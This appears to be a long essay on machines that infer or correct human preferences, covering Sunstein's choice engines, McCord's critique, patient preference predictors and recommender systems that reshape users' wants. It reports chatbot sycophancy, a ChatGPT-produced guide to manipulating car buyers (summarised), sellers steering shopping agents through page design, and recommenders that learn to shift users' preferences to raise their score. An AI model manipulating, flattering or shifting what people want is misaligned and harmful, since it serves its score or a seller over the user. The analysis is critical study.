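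*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often struggle to put their motives into words, even when asked. Its system infers motives from records of what people do on their computers. A language model first describes what the user did, then groups observations that recur or conflict and suggests a motive for each group. It repeats the process on these suggestions to find patterns across several days. In one example, a student has a chatbot do her homework, but other evidence suggests that she loves learning and has taken on too much. An assistant given only the evidence of the homework might offer to do more of it. If it had also inferred her motives, it could set aside time for her to study instead.

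On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the system's insights an average of 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier system's. They rated its insights somewhat less accurate than the earlier system's, with averages of 1.30 and 1.72. Zhao and colleagues then had the system observe 12 people for at least four days each and suggest things it could do for them. Participants rated these suggestions better at meeting their underlying needs than suggestions from an assistant without the insights, and equally useful in the short term.

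These results are encouraging for a personal assistant, but a plausible motive does not show which behaviour is the mistake. The student may want to learn and be giving in to pressure when she hands over her homework. Or she may mainly want the degree and like to think of herself as someone who loves learning. Her own rating would usually be good evidence, but not if she is flattering herself.

### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

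Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the machine explicit assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. They argue that people must already rely on some assumptions of this kind, since people often agree about when somebody else is behaving irrationally. For instance, a rule that nobody consistently pursues the opposite of what they want would exclude the reversed pairs.

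They also suggest looking inside the process that produces a decision. Their example is Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand who decides to stay in against Bob. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is even better. She makes the same decision in both cases, but through a different calculation. If Alice were a computer program with clearly labelled parts, a reader could see which calculation she was making. To do the same with a human brain, researchers would first have to work out what its parts represent.

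A machine can also infer goals that a person's behaviour has not revealed from the person's other goals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a person who does not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A machine could infer this from the person's wish to stay healthy. Similarly, a smoker who hopes to play football with his grandchildren has a reason to care about his lungs. But that does not settle how much smoking he would give up to protect them, since he may also value smoking for its own sake.

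Different normative assumptions lead to different treatment of the same man. Suppose he understands the risks and makes the same choice however it is presented. By Bernheim and Taubinsky's test, he is making no mistake, so a machine that used the test would leave him alone. Sunstein proposes judging such conflicts by welfare over time. If that means counting present and future equally, a machine that followed his proposal would treat each cigarette as a loss of 2 points and try to stop him. Both machines could predict his smoking perfectly, so their makers could not use predictive accuracy to choose between the two assumptions.

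## AI choice engines that correct consumers' biases

Anyone who builds a machine to correct people's choices has to decide which choices count as mistakes. Sunstein counts a choice as a mistake if the person would have chosen differently with adequate information and without behavioural biases. He calls machines that correct such mistakes choice engines. He introduced the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it in *Brave New World?* (2024) and connected it to the liberal tradition in *Liberal AI* (2026).

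A choice engine takes information about a person and their preferences and returns one or more recommendations. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery. The engine could be a simple rule about what similar people usually prefer, or a language model. Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog would suit a house in the suburbs and found the answer almost perfectly matched his own tastes.

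Sunstein wants choice engines to correct consumers' biases as well as help them search, because measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on people who struggle to. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing them. A label can therefore improve the average diet while doing little for the people it was meant to help except make them feel ashamed. An engine with information about its users could show the warning only to those who would benefit.

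### Two buyers and one hybrid

Sunstein's main example is buying a car. He cites research by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues on how buyers responded when some cars' misstated fuel-economy ratings were corrected. Buyers acted as if a dollar of future fuel costs were equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price.

Suppose a hybrid costs $2,000 more than the petrol version of the same car. It saves about $620 a year in fuel for ten years, which is worth roughly $5,000 in today's money at 4% interest. Maya and Owen both count each dollar of fuel savings as 30 cents. The petrol car accelerates better, which is worth $1,000 to Maya and $3,500 to Owen. (All these numbers are invented.) Left alone, Maya values switching to the hybrid at

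0.3 × 5,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = −$1,500

and Owen values it at −$4,000, so both buy the petrol car. A choice engine counts the fuel savings in full but leaves their tastes alone. For Maya, the hybrid then comes out ahead by

5,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = +$2,000

while for Owen it still falls short by $500. The engine recommends the hybrid to Maya and the petrol car to Owen. A rule that allowed only hybrids would give Maya the same benefit but cost Owen $500, and a fuel label would probably change neither purchase, judging by Allcott and Knittel's experiments.

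Personalisation is meant to limit the engine to means paternalism. The engine corrects how Maya and Owen account for money but uses their own valuations of everything else. It therefore needs an estimate of how much each of them values acceleration, which their purchases alone would not reveal because both chose the same car.

Sunstein would also allow engines to count harm to other people. If the hybrid avoids 15 tons of carbon emissions and each ton does $100 of damage, the engine adds $1,500 to the hybrid's score, and the hybrid then beats the petrol car by $1,000 for Owen as well. The engine may have good reason to recommend the hybrid, but it would be doing so for other people's benefit, so labelling it "Best For You" would mislead Owen. Sunstein suggests that engines could show rankings with and without the harm to others.

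### How hard the engine pushes

Sunstein grades engines for retirement plans by how paternalistic they are, and his grades carry over to cars. They matter most when the engine has misjudged someone. Suppose it guesses Owen's tastes from his age and income and wrongly concludes that he cares as little about acceleration as Maya does:

| Degree of paternalism | What the engine does | Result for Owen |
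|---|---|---|
| None | Lists suitable cars and their costs | He buys the petrol car |
| Mild | Marks the hybrid "Best For You" | He can ignore the advice |
| Moderate | Asks whether he is sure and adds extra clicks | He gets the petrol car after some annoyance |
| High | Blocks the petrol car | He loses $500 |

Sunstein generally favours choice engines that leave people free to decline, but he does not rule out compulsion where strong evidence shows that present bias is widespread and harmful. Choice engines could replace fuel-economy standards or help people choose among the cars that the standards allow.

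Owen's freedom to decline protects him only if he uses it. If he habitually accepts whatever the engine marks as best, the mild version costs him the same $500 as the ban.

### Free choice when the machine knows more

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein presents Mill and Hayek as the defining defenders of the view that people should choose for themselves because they know best. Brendan McCord sets out what follows from this view in *Brave New Nudge* (2026), a Cosmos Institute essay criticising *Liberal AI*. If people should choose because they know best, the case for leaving them alone weakens once a machine knows more than they do about their biases, the gaps in their information and what they will want next year.

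Sunstein concludes that choice engines can improve people's lives while respecting their autonomy and dignity. He also argues that people should keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things.

The argument that people differ becomes weaker as engines improve. It is a good argument against a ban that treats Maya and Owen alike, but a much weaker one against an engine with exact information about what each of them wants. If such an engine existed, Sunstein would have to defend the right to decline on grounds of autonomy or dignity, which don't depend on who has better information. Present systems can estimate Owen's fuel bill better than he can, but they mostly have to rely on him to say how much he values acceleration.

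### Engines with biases and sellers with motives

Sunstein lists three main dangers. An engine may be too crude, like the one that judged Owen by his age and income. It may have its own biases, including some that nobody has yet named. And its designers may want to exploit buyers.

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, which Sunstein cites, provides evidence for the second danger. Yang Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests for 18 common human biases, and the models responded as people typically do in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems with a definite mathematical answer but showed more bias on problems that depended on preferences. Both models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a system that adds up fuel costs correctly will also weigh them sensibly against other things.

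Sellers may also be able to steer the engine itself. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites recent experiments suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to defaults and other aspects of how choices are presented. A dealer could design a web page to influence the buyer's shopping assistant, and the buyer might never see the page.

A seller who wants to exploit a bias needs the same knowledge as a choice engine that corrects it. A dealer who knows that Maya counts a dollar of fuel as 30 cents can offer her $400 off a car that will use an extra $1,000 of fuel. She counts the extra fuel as $300, so the offer looks like a gain of $100, but it leaves her $600 worse off. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it produced ten techniques, such as showing a luxury model first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price.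 The guide began and ended with ethical advice, which Sunstein notes a seller could easily ignore.

He therefore wants governments to extend consumer protection to choice engines. For example, the law might restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none. He leaves open whether the designers of choice engines should count as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first.

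### Choosing as practice

McCord is more worried about an engine that works exactly as Sunstein hopes. In McCord's reading, Mill valued choosing partly because it develops people's perception, judgment and ability to tell what matters, which grow with use as muscles do. Sunstein has noticed this side of Mill too, and McCord quotes his remark that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic". McCord objects that Sunstein then uses only the epistemic argument.

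Maya may get a better car without ever asking herself how much she cares about acceleration. McCord thinks this would be trivial once but serious if it happened with every important choice for ten years. She would have more agency (the capacity to get what she wants) but less autonomy, which for McCord means determining for herself what to want.

McCord similarly argues that much of the knowledge Hayek valued does not exist until people act. Owen may have to drive both cars to find out what acceleration is worth to him. If an engine uses a typical figure for that value and he skips the test drives, he may never form a preference that the engine could get wrong.

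McCord's best evidence comes from schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

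Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version of it. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and its instructions told it to give hints without giving away the answer. Out of 100, the average results were roughly as follows:

| | Practice score | Exam score |
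|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because students had used it as a crutch, rather than because of its errors, although it gave the right answer only about half the time. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam scores.

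*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults. In the second experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers later removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 71% and the others 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused that difference. Their pay didn't depend on solving the problems correctly, which may have made it easier to stop trying.

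McCord cites the 48% and the 17% but does not mention the tutor, whose results suggest that the harm depends on how a machine helps. A field experiment by the economist Sebastian Gallegos also suggests this. Exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and Gallegos attributed the gains less to students' adopting an AI assistant than to guidance on how to use it. A choice engine built like the tutor would ask Maya what she would give up for better acceleration, show her ten years of fuel costs and let her work out the answer.

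Sunstein's proposal allows for this. He imagines a "Tell Me Everything" engine and a "Keep It Simple" one, and people could choose between them. But he also suggests that an AI system might assign people to one by predicting which they would choose if informed and unbiased. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how language models answer subjective personal questions, gives some reason to doubt such predictions. When the researchers had models first decide what a user wanted, the leading companies' closed models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer in 49–58% of cases, compared with 0–8% for models with openly available weights. The version Maya got could depend more on which company built her engine than on what she wanted.

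The experiments also offer only indirect support for McCord's larger claim. Solving fractions is a skill with right answers, and students take mathematics classes to learn it. Few people buy cars to get better at buying them, and most buy them too rarely to get much practice. Sunstein's closest reply is that behavioural economics teaches that "life is hard", not that people are stupid. Someone who lets an engine choose the refrigerator may have more attention left for decisions about work or family. McCord's objection is much stronger if the engine takes over those decisions too.

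The argument is also awkward to turn into a rule. If Maya does not care about developing her judgment, withholding the engine for the sake of her character would itself be ends paternalism. McCord does not call for a ban, and can say that people should know what they may lose. Those who value their own judgment would then have a reason of their own to prefer the engine that gives hints.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

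McCord's second objection concerns Sunstein's standard, which is what Maya would choose without her biases. Applying it requires separating her biases from her preferences, and McCord argues that the engine will necessarily be what separates them. Maya will then move toward the engine's model of her while feeling that she is getting closer to what she really wants. McCord calls this gradual transfer of priorities from the person to the system "constitutional drift".

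For some financial choices, Sunstein has a good answer. Suppose Maya did not care about acceleration and could borrow the extra $2,000 at 8% interest over five years. She would repay about $500 a year and save $620 in fuel, so she would have $120 more in each of those years and $620 more in each of the next five. Because the hybrid leaves her with more money every year, the petrol car is a dominated option however impatient she is. An engine can therefore treat it as a mistake without deciding how much she ought to care about the future.

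This argument does not work for health. People cannot borrow against their future health, so an engine advising a smoker has to weigh present pleasure against later illness, and behaviour alone does not show whether the smoker's own weighting is a mistake. The argument also fails for the real Maya unless the engine knows how much she would pay for acceleration.

In these harder cases, Sunstein concedes that a man who cares little about himself next year might regard that later self as a different person. But he explicitly assumes that they are the same person, and that a rational agent adds up well-being across a whole life, with some discount for the chance of dying and for the interest that money can earn. Present bias is any neglect of the future that a "reasonable" discount rate cannot explain, and he insists that regulators demonstrate it rather than just assert it.

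This is his best reply to McCord, because people can read, dispute and change a standard that someone has written down. An engine could display its discount rate and let Maya set her own. But the reply addresses only who sets the standard. The standard still overrides some people's present priorities, and those who reject it may not have misunderstood anything.

A language model may also apply standards that nobody wrote down. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) had three models choose between options in everyday dilemmas and inferred their values from the choices. All three consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection, which they ranked last. A woman deciding whether to take a job far from her ageing parents might get advice that leans towards the job. If she mistook this for the correction of an excessive attachment to home, the engine would have replaced one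 of her ends. The models were forced to choose, however, and might be more even-handed in a real conversation.

### Losing the ability to disagree

McCord's last objection is that deferring to an engine is self-reinforcing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Maya picks the better option 70% of the time and the engine picks it 80% of the time, so she starts to defer. After some years without practice, her own rate has fallen to 50%. Deferring now improves her chances by 30 percentage points, up from 10, so she has even more reason to continue. McCord claims that under Sunstein's framework, every step would count as a success, and Maya would be indistinguishable from someone who chooses well unaided.

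Sunstein's framework can do better than that, because lost skill also affects welfare. Let *q* be the share of decisions for which she has no engine and must rely on her own weakened judgment. Her average success rate is then

80 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 80 − 30*q*

per cent, compared with the 70% she would have kept by choosing for herself. Deferring is better only if *q* is less than a third. If instead a seller has taken over the engine for those decisions, so that it picks the better option only 20% of the time, and she no longer notices, the limit falls to a sixth. McCord warns of exactly this, since people who have stopped exercising their judgment are the least able to tell when an engine has begun to work against them. Sunstein's legal safeguards are therefore more important the more people rely on engines. The calculation still leaves out any value that Maya places on deciding for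 herself.

It is uncertain whether people come to defer in this way. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people who discussed a dilemma with a language model shifted their value priorities towards a more personal focus, but only temporarily. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked an AI system's advice better than another person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when real incentives were at stake. That study concerned decisions affecting other people, such as how much to give. Neither experiment resembles years of reliance on a trusted engine.

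McCord's account also assumes an engine that pushes people towards its own view, whereas ordinary chatbots often favour the user's. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of choice, mostly standard problems from economics and related fields. The researchers recorded which way each participant was inclined before consulting a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that inclination, and gave 63% more arguments for the inclination than against it. The researchers point out that a flattering reply can still contain useful facts or objections that the user had missed.

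An inclination is different from a goal. Maya leans towards the petrol car but wants to spend her money well, so an engine that served that goal would have to argue against the petrol car. A chatbot like the one in the experiment would instead tend to give her more reasons to buy it.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, prompting models to consider users' long-term goals did not sufficiently reduce their tendency to hand down answers. *Position* (2026) calls on companies to offer at least one mode trained to achieve results such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, instead of momentary approval. Users would have to opt in, and the model would state its objectives, justify any disagreement and let them overrule it. If Maya opted in, she would be agreeing in advance to hear the case for the hybrid, but someone would still have to decide how to measure her regret.

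## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient cannot correct a doctor who misjudges their wishes, as a user can correct a choice engine, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Suppose the patient with the throat tumour can no longer communicate. With the same odds and scale as before, surgery scores 0.8 × *v*, where *v* is the value the patient puts on survival without a voice, and radiotherapy scores 60. Surgery is better only if *v* is above 75. The doctors have good values for P but lack the patient's U, which several research groups want machines to help supply.

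### Deciding as the patient would have

In many countries, a relative or another surrogate decides for the patient under a standard called substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if able to decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made.

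Surrogates may also use a "best interests" standard, which is based on the patient's overall well-being, but for the throat patient that depends on *v* too. Written instructions would help, but most people never leave any, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing ones often do not cover the situation that arises.

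Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that compared patients' wishes in hypothetical medical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

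Surrogates' own values may be part of the problem. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which these values seemed to influence what surrogates recommended for patients with dementia. The volunteers in Cologne similarly expected strangers to make much the same choices as the volunteers would.

### From survey data to a model of one patient

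Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a statistical "patient preference predictor" could do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. They then train a statistical model to predict people's wishes from their characteristics. When a patient loses the ability to decide, staff enter the patient's characteristics, and the model returns a probability, such as an 80% chance that the patient would refuse resuscitation.

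*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposed a version based on the individual. Developers take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on material by or about the patient, which might include emails, health records, questionnaires, interviews and social media posts. Doctors or relatives describe the medical situation and the options, and the model predicts what the patient would want.

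The model could also give reasons. In one of the group's examples, it cites an email from 1990 in which the patient, John, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. The email might not have produced the prediction, but John's family could read it and judge how much it matters.

Critics have found many technical faults in the proposal. They point out, for example, that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media, and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a language model's answer. A model might also fall back on opinions common in its general training data, which would be worst for patients with unusual values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the critics at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that these difficulties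 are real but think that only experiments can show how serious they are.

### How accurate are the predictions?

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such experiment with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the participants' own partners.

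The comparison with partners is more informative than comparing 70.6% with the 68% from the older review, because the review covered different people and questions. An accuracy figure also means little unless we know how opinions were split. If 70% of people want CPR, predicting that every person wants it will be right 70% of the time, even with no information about the individual.

Two studies tested GPT-4 on artificial patients whose answers researchers had generated from real patients' responses. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated 50 cancer patients who chose between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

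The group's later study, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), used 605 artificial kidney patients choosing between two transplants. GPT-4 predicted their choices with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. The task is probably easier with artificial patients, because a formula with some randomness produces their choices. Real patients may also be frightened or have misunderstood the question.

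*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, from a test of a prototype built on GPT-4o with 15 people in Singapore. Participants told the system which activities they valued, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided whether they would want CPR in each. They saw the system's recommendation and reasoning only after deciding. They said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

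In nine of those 65 cases, however, the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant agreed with the recommendation after reading the explanation. The system matched the original choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. The sample is far too small to show that the personal information helped.

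Earp and colleagues are more hopeful about a study in which language models imitated 1,052 real people on the basis of long interviews. The models' survey answers reached about 85% of the consistency with which the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy about treatment would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the two percentages measure different things. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% on this scale matches

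0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

of them, which is exactly the figure for surrogates.

Nobody can check whether a predictor is right about a patient who cannot decide. Patients who die cannot say whether the decision was right, and those who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on people who can still answer and assume that the results also hold for people who cannot.

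### Predicting a wish and obeying it

Some critics would object to using a model to predict patients' wishes even if its predictions were always right. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes one objection, that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or income. Suppose a model predicts that a retired teacher would refuse a ventilator, based on the fact that most people with her background would. The prediction may be right, but it isn't based on anything she thought or said.

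The personalised predictor partly answers this, because it would use what she wrote. The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped to build the Swiss models, still object that a language model cannot understand the personal reasoning behind her wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's wishes about treatment in a coma without understanding why he holds them. They add that surrogates often guess wrong, even though they are supposed to understand the patient's reasons.

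This is a good reply if the purpose of substituted judgment is to give patients the treatment they would want, but it is less convincing if the purpose is to let them decide. Suppose a woman wants to borrow her neighbour's ladder and is almost certain that he would agree. If he is on a long flight, her prediction is a fairly good reason to take the ladder. It is still not his permission, and if he were at home she would have to ask. Substituted judgment is like the case where he is away, because doctors act on a prediction when the patient cannot decide. A more accurate prediction is a better substitute for the patient's decision, but it does not mean that the patient has decided.

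A patient can close some of this gap in advance. Earp and colleagues think using the predictor should be the default if the patient is known to have wanted it, much as a driver can choose to let a self-driving car steer. They also welcome a suggestion by the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the system could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while still able to. Doctors would then be following the person's own instructions.

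Without such approval, the predictor's output is only evidence, and its defenders present it that way because they want relatives and doctors to remain responsible for the decision. Some patients have no relatives to ask, and six of the 15 participants in Singapore could not name anyone they would trust with that role. For such patients, a prediction of modest accuracy may be the only evidence a doctor has of what they in particular would want. Several critics warn that when there is a family, a numerical answer could be hard to resist, even if everyone calls it advice.

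### Could a predictor overrule a patient who can speak?

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A good enough predictor might therefore seem a better guide to what patients want than what they say on a particular day.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a patient has a settled preference about CPR, and what the patient says on any given day matches it 80% of the time. Answers on two different days will then agree

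0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. Suppose also that a predictor matches the settled preference 90% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to the patient's. (All these numbers are invented.) The predictor and the patient will disagree

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%

of the time. The predictor is right in 18 of those 26 percentage points, or 69% of the disagreements. If the only aim were to satisfy the settled preference, doctors should follow the machine whenever the patient contradicted it.

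Defenders of predictors propose them for patients who cannot decide. For adults who can, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* gives the usual principle of respecting their autonomy and being guided by their wishes. Concerns about accuracy lend this principle some support, because the tests described above treat what people say as the correct answer and so count every disagreement as the machine's error. In the invented example, the predictor would score only 74% on such a test, and nobody would know that it matched the settled preference 90% of the time. Researchers could try using answers that people gave repeatedly or after long reflection, but they would first have to decide which answers revealed the settled preference.

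The patient may also have no settled preference. Someone who wants CPR in March and refuses it in June may have meant both answers. If all the changes are like this, each answer is right on the day the patient gives it, and the predictor is wrong whenever it disagrees with the patient. The two explanations fit the same record of answers, just as different goals fitted the smoker's behaviour. The same difficulty arises with Mr. R., who asked his doctors, days after his accident, to disconnect his ventilator. A model trained on his earlier messages would probably predict that he wanted to live. It would have no data from him about life on a ventilator, so its prediction could not show whether he was in shock or had changed his mind.

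These are reasons to doubt that a predictor could be accurate enough, and better evidence might remove some of them. They do not explain why a patient's refusal should stand even if the predictor is right. Earp and colleagues, for example, want the predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values rather than reproduce choices that come from irrational fear or weakness of will. They would not withhold intravenous drugs from an incapacitated patient just because a morbid fear of needles had once kept that patient from consenting.

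Suppose such a patient refuses a drip on Monday, while still competent, and loses consciousness on Tuesday. The predictor recommends the drip on both days, using the same data and with the same accuracy. If doctors may follow it on Tuesday but not on Monday, the reason must be the patient's authority to decide, since the predictions are equally good. This is what Groll means by treating a person's will as structurally decisive. Someone who rejects that authority and cares only about satisfying the patient's deeper values has no principled reason to wait until the patient loses consciousness.

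The rule also depends on how doctors judge competence. A doctor who trusts the predictor may start to treat a patient's disagreement with it as a sign of confusion. Patients would then keep the right to refuse only if their answer matched the prediction. To avoid this, doctors would have to assess whether the patient understands the situation and can reason about it, without counting the disagreement as evidence of incapacity.

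A predictor could still be useful to a patient who can speak. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, presents the system as a "co-pilot" that points out conflicts among a person's priorities and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. Mr. R. could reread what he had told his wife and then decide for himself. But the page cites the 86.7% agreement as an early result, and that figure includes the nine decisions in which people adopted the system's view after first choosing the opposite. Their agreement does not show whether they recognised their own values in the system's explanation or simply found it persuasive.

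## Recommender systems that change what people want

The prototype in Singapore gave each participant one explanation per decision. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees, may act on the same person dozens of times a day for years. These systems usually favour items they predict the person will click on, watch or buy, and what people see can affect what they later want to see. The calculations so far have mostly treated U as fixed, but a recommender system may change it.

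Most platforms choose posts to earn money rather than to benefit their users, so they are not paternalists. But a charity that built a recommender system purely to give people what they want would face the same difficulty.

### A higher score from a different want

Suppose a user wants B, which might be long essays on local history. Good essays are scarce, so the system can satisfy this want only half the time. It has plenty of A, which might be celebrity gossip, and could satisfy someone who wanted A 90% of the time. It could also spend one period, with a score of 0, turning the user toward A. (The numbers are invented.) If the system serves B for ten periods, it scores

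10 × 0.5 = 5.0

If it turns the user toward A first, it scores

0 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.1

These totals are based on what the user wants in each period. The second course scores 0 if we use what the user originally wanted, because the user never gets another good essay.

From the second period on, the system gives the user what the user then wants. A rule to accept people's ends and improve only the means therefore does not rule out changing the user's wants in this way, unless it also specifies whether it applies to people's current ends or their later ones. If turning users toward A earns more, reinforcement learning can produce that behaviour without the designers planning or even thinking of it.

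In this example, the change pays off within three periods, when it scores 1.8 against 1.5. It does not even have to work reliably. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that the system goes back to serving B if it fails. The total is then

9 × (0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)) = 4.5 + 3.6*p*

which exceeds 5 once *p* is above 14%. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a system that can forecast how each user will react can also pick out the users who are easiest to change.

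### A model of changing wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then needs the probability

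T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that the situation changes from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action *a*. The score for this step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on which θ does the scoring. The same event can be good by the person's old standards and bad by the new ones.

If one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, there is nothing to argue about. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this now, and scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. After *n* exposures, the running total is

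−100 + 100(*n* − 1)

which is positive from the third exposure onwards. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Most people would object to this. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, the system could make Bob practise the piano, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores and probabilities don't capture the difference between the piano and the conspiracy theories, so a system cannot work it out from them.

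One possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and a change that the system cannot undo. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the long-run average score after it is higher than the best average without it. In the A and B example, the averages are 0.9 and 0.5. A system that planned only one period ahead would leave that user alone, but it would also ignore later effects, such as the loss of a user's trust after a misleading headline earns a click. This was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

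### Whose wants should count?

Someone has to decide which of a person's changing wants to use when scoring outcomes. The A and B example scored each period by what the user wanted in that period, and so favoured the change. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this rule, because users click on what they want at the time.

Another rule uses the person's *final* wants to score the whole history. This has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more freedom, since the person's earlier objections no longer count. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he approves even of the first exposure, so converting him becomes worthwhile after a single step.

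A system that counts only the person's *initial* wants gives the right answer for the user who wanted B, scoring 5 for leaving the user alone and 0 for the change. But if the user later tires of local history for reasons of their own, the system will keep serving essays and may even try to revive the interest. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wants, it will keep him one and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Asking him again every year may not help, because he will keep giving the same answer.

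Satisfying a person's initial wants can also require a change that the person will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it does not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and score every period of it at −10. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

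Carroll and colleagues also examine five less obvious rules:

| Rule for scoring | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use the wants the person would have developed without the system | It allows for natural change | It can still push Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural path |
| Use current wants, but forbid any effect on how they develop | It prevents influence | It often permits only doing nothing |
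| Use current wants and ignore all later periods | It removes any reason to invest in a change | It still rewards misleading headlines |
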